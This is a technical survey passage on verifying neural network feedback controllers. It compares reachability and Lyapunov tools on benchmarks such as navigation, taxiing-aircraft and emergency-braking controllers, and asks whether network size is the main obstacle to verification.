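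A failed check that returns a violating state is more informative than an "unknown" from a reachability tool, because engineers can simulate the system from that state. If the trajectory hits an obstacle or never settles, they have a real counterexample to the controller. If it converges, they have a reason to change V or to reduce ρ and certify a smaller region. A check that times out returns no such state, so it is as inconclusive as an "unknown".

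A failed check also matters less when the controller can still be trained. Shi and colleagues suggest training both networks further in that case, since this may tighten the bounds. They add that for some systems more training may never make the check pass, for instance if the state has too many dimensions.

The objection is stronger for a controller that is already in use, because then only V can change. Under mild continuity conditions, a stable system always has some Lyapunov function, but the theorem that guarantees this doesn't give a practical way to find one, let alone one that a verifier can check quickly. The controllers in the closed-loop competition are fixed, whereas CT-BaB's fast proofs are for controllers that could be adjusted until they were easy to verify.

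## Testing whether network size is the obstacle

Nearly all the closed-loop proofs described so far concern small networks, so the tools may fail once a controller gets too large. We can test this by comparing controllers of the same size, which should be about equally hard to verify if size is the main obstacle.

### Two controllers with the same architecture

The navigation benchmark allows this comparison because its two controllers have the same layers, plant, control step, initial set and specification. Sasaki and colleagues designed it this way to measure how training affects verification. The standard controller comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. Training for the robust controller replaced each state with a set of nearby states and updated the weights using the whole set, much as in certified training.

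| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s with 640 boxes | Proved in 22 s with 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | Proved in 33 s with 225 boxes |

CORA took 181 times as long on the standard controller. CROWN-Reach needed 26 times as many boxes but took only six times as long, probably because it processes boxes in parallel and 25 boxes are too few to use the hardware fully. The gap also appears in the Euler version of the benchmark, where Akinwande and colleagues measured a 36-fold difference for CORA and an eightfold difference for CLIPPER.

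Both networks have 128 hidden neurons and 4,610 parameters, so size can't explain the difference in their results. Their weights differ, which could matter in two ways. The robust network may respond more smoothly, which would tighten the bounds. It may also steer the robot further from the obstacle or bring nearby trajectories together faster, so that even loose bounds would be sufficient. The published results don't separate these effects, and they cover only one network from each training method.

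The competition's two double-pendulum controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust", don't provide a second test because they have different control steps and specifications, and the more robust controller violates its specification.

### Size and running time

The other benchmarks show no clear link between network size and running time either. The table lists the proved controllers that have published layer widths and a plant modeled by a differential equation.

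| Controller | Hidden neurons | CORA (seconds) | CROWN-Reach (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, tanh | 60 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 60 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Navigation, robust | 128 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Navigation, standard | 128 | 412 | 135 |
| Attitude control | 192 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 33 | 3,466 |
| Unicycle | 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

CORA took at most 3.4 times as long on the 500-neuron controller as on the 60-neuron ones, and CROWN-Reach took less than twice as long. But CROWN-Reach's times for two controllers with 192 neurons each differ by a factor of about 1,000. Other differences between these benchmarks therefore affect the time much more than network size does. The table can't rule out an effect of size, because the plants, horizons and initial sets also vary.

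The table leaves out the docking controller, which has 512 hidden neurons and no proof for its full initial set. JuliaReach verified the same network for a smaller initial set, which suggests that network size alone does not explain the missing proof.

### The same tools in both competitions

Two development teams work on both kinds of verification. CROWN-Reach and α,β-CROWN share auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation. α,β-CROWN used it to prove all its queries on VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million neurons, while the controllers that CROWN-Reach has proved in the competition have at most a thousand each. CORA entered both competitions. According to Ladner and colleagues, it took part in open-loop benchmarks with networks of up to 68 million parameters and finished sixth of 13 tools. The VGG-16 proofs are better evidence, because a tool can enter a benchmark without proving its queries.

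They rule out the explanation that bound propagation itself can't process more than about a thousand neurons. The amount of arithmetic isn't the problem either. Even with 640 boxes, bounding the navigation controller once at each of the 30 control steps takes fewer multiplications than classifying one image with VGG-16. CROWN-Reach therefore probably spent most of its 135 seconds on the plant.

There are many other differences that the comparison doesn't control for. An image query usually has a narrower input set and a simpler property, and it doesn't involve a plant.

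The tools also use different methods in the two settings. α,β-CROWN can split neurons, whereas CROWN-Reach refines its result by splitting the initial set. CORA uses ordinary zonotopes on a GPU for open-loop queries and polynomial zonotopes for feedback loops. Some of the difference in scale could therefore come from techniques that the developers haven't carried over.

### Controllers that read camera images

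Large networks are most useful in a feedback loop when the controller takes camera images as input. Verifying such a loop requires a description of every image the camera might produce in a given state, and no equation provides one. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Its inputs are two state variables and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for variations such as the visibility of a painted line. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only four inputs, regardless of how many pixels the images have.

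Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The controller estimates both from a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, using its estimates. The verification has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed values of the latent variables.
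3. Use the plant's equations to find every cell the aircraft might occupy at the next time step.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell.

The tool analyses the network only in step 2, so a longer horizon requires no further network queries. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there from then on.

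The generator alone has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 1,024 in total, more than any controller in the 2026 closed-loop competition. The combined network is now an open-loop benchmark in VNN-COMP as well, where the queries ask whether its output stays close to a linear approximation. Ladner and colleagues list it with 203,000 parameters, three times as many as the docking controller. (The generator's layer widths alone give about 232,000, so the combined version probably merges two adjacent linear layers.)

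This is a closed-loop proof for a network much larger than those in the competition, but it depends on the system having only two state variables. At the same resolution, covering the navigation robot's four state variables would take 268 million cells, and covering the quadrotor's 12 would take about 2 × 10²⁵.

Network size was still a constraint. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a smaller, fully connected network to imitate it, because most verifiers at the time required that format. They made this network large enough to produce realistic images but small enough to verify. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator's training data came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof doesn't cover a different runway or snow.

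### Same network, tighter treatment of the loop

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) returned to the taxiing aircraft and looked for the sources of over-approximation. The original method passes only the range of the steering angle to the plant, so it loses track of which angle belongs to which state. This is the dependency problem. The method also enlarges the result to whole cells at every step. Cai and colleagues first joined the plant to the network, so that the analysis could match steering angles to states. They then unrolled two control steps, so that the enlargement happened less often.

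With the original method, the region where the aircraft settles covers 661 cells. Joining the plant to the network reduces this to 383, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 240. The network is the same in all three runs, so nearly two thirds of the original region was excess caused by how the method handled the loop.

An attempt with α,β-CROWN also failed for a reason that had little to do with the number of neurons. The aircraft's equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90 degrees. The tool's first bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees, so its bound on the next state was infinite. Cai and colleagues instead analyzed the network exactly with nnenum and bounded the aircraft's equations separately.

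Their emergency-braking system is a harder test. Its images contain 24 times as many values as the runway images, and the generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers. Unrolling three steps left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even where the car was nearly stationary and almost 60 metres from the obstacle.

The reason is the size of the cells, each of which covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. In the slowest row of cells, a car moves at most 0.015 metres in one control step of 0.05 seconds. That can be enough to cross into the next cell, and the method then has to treat every point in that cell as reachable. In the computation, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per step, 40 times as far as a real car could, until it appears to hit the obstacle.

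If this is the main problem, longer control steps should help, because the car moves further between enlargements. Cai and colleagues tested this by lowering the control rate:

| Control rate | Time covered by three steps | Cells left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 0.15 s | 38.7% |
| 10 per second | 0.30 s | 7.4% |
| 5 per second | 0.60 s | 3.5% |

The network didn't get smaller, yet the undecided share fell by a factor of 11. The slower controller is slightly worse at braking (at the lowest rate, simulations found a collision in 4.4% more cells), so the three rows describe different physical systems. But worse braking would not make safety easier to prove, so the less frequent enlargement is the likely cause.

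Network size has an indirect effect here, because it kept α,β-CROWN from unrolling more than three steps. With a smaller network, the tool could probably have unrolled more steps and lost less precision between them.

Cai and colleagues also tried a larger version with 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the main component of transformers. Three-step analysis proved 5,707 cells safe and left only 7.8% undecided. A larger network can therefore leave fewer cells undecided than a smaller one, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because each controller has its own image generator and the control rates may differ.

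### Replacing the network with one number

Another way to handle a large network is to summarise it by its gain, also called its Lipschitz constant. A network N has gain L if

|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. The rest of the proof then uses L and the plant, so it doesn't get any larger when the network gains more layers.

In the earlier example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, the distance between two trajectories halves at every step. A proof that uses only the controller's gain, 0.7, has to allow that distance to grow by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, because the gain contains no information about which direction the controller pushes. A controller that always outputs zero also satisfies the gain condition, and with that controller x grows without limit. A proof based only on gain can therefore never work for a plant that is unstable on its own.

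*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with two more detailed ones. The most detailed describes every neuron in a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix. The matrix has a row for each neuron, so it grows with the network. The paper's own method summarises all layers except the last, but keeps more information about how the network interacts with the plant than a single gain does. The size of its main calculation depends only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers.

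They tested all three on a linear plant with five state variables, using networks of 20 to 5,000 layers with 50 neurons each. Each figure below is an upper limit on how strongly a change in an outside disturbance can affect the system's output, so lower is better. For the two scalable methods, the table gives the best result from several ways of estimating gains.

| Layers | Neurons | Every neuron described | Reduced method | Single gain |
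|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 100 | 5,000 | Out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | 250,000 | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

The largest network has about 12.7 million parameters, nearly 200 times as many as the docking controller, and the calculation ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Size is the obstacle for the method that describes every neuron, because that method ran out of memory at 80 layers. The other two methods overcame this obstacle by discarding detail.

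This closed-loop guarantee covers a very large network and holds for all time, but the problem is easier than the competition's. The plant is linear and stable without the network. All three methods require that stability because they allow each neuron's slope to be anything from 0 to 1, which includes the case where the network never responds. The property is also weaker, because a limit on sensitivity to disturbances doesn't show that a robot avoids an obstacle or arrives on time.

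Wang and colleagues also built a version of the docking problem with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, as in the competition. They used a conventional linear controller for the main steering and trained the network to add a bounded correction. The detailed method limited the effect of thrust disturbances to a factor of 1.15, the reduced method to 1.23 and the single gain to 1.79. These results don't resolve the competition's docking benchmark, which has a different controller and a different property to verify.

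### Whether anyone has tried larger controllers

Nobody has entered a controller with more than a thousand neurons in the closed-loop competition, so its published sizes don't show the largest controller the tools can verify. The choice of benchmarks has probably kept the networks small, for several reasons. A controller that reads at most 12 numbers may not need millions of parameters, and verifying one that reads images requires a model of the camera. According to Cai and colleagues, most closed-loop tools, including those in the 2023 competition, did not support convolutional networks.

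But the choice of benchmarks also depends on what the tools can do, since developers have little reason to propose a controller with a million parameters while smaller ones remain unsolved. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach became more than twice as fast on several benchmarks, and its time on the first double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Yet which specifications were proved, refuted or left undecided stayed essentially the same across the four tools.

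Some researchers blame network size directly. Cai and colleagues write that tools that accept convolutional networks produce large over-approximations at each step when the network is large. Akinwande and colleagues say that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. Both claims are plausible for the tools they describe.

A direct test would enlarge a controller without changing its behaviour, the plant or the specification. Wang and colleagues' depth experiment comes close, but a network with more layers generally computes a different function, and their plants are linear.

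To isolate size, one could replace each hidden neuron in the navigation controller with 100 identical copies and divide each copy's outgoing weights by 100. The new network would have 12,800 hidden neurons and about 41 million parameters, but it would compute the same actions. With the same slopes, CROWN would also give the same bounds, because the copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's. The robot's computed reachable set would therefore be no wider, and only the time spent on the network would increase. A tool that splits neurons would slow down more, since it might have to split every copy separately.

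Such a network is artificial, and a controller with 41 million parameters trained from scratch would probably compute a more complicated function with looser bounds. The standard and robust navigation controllers show that training can make this kind of difference without adding neurons.
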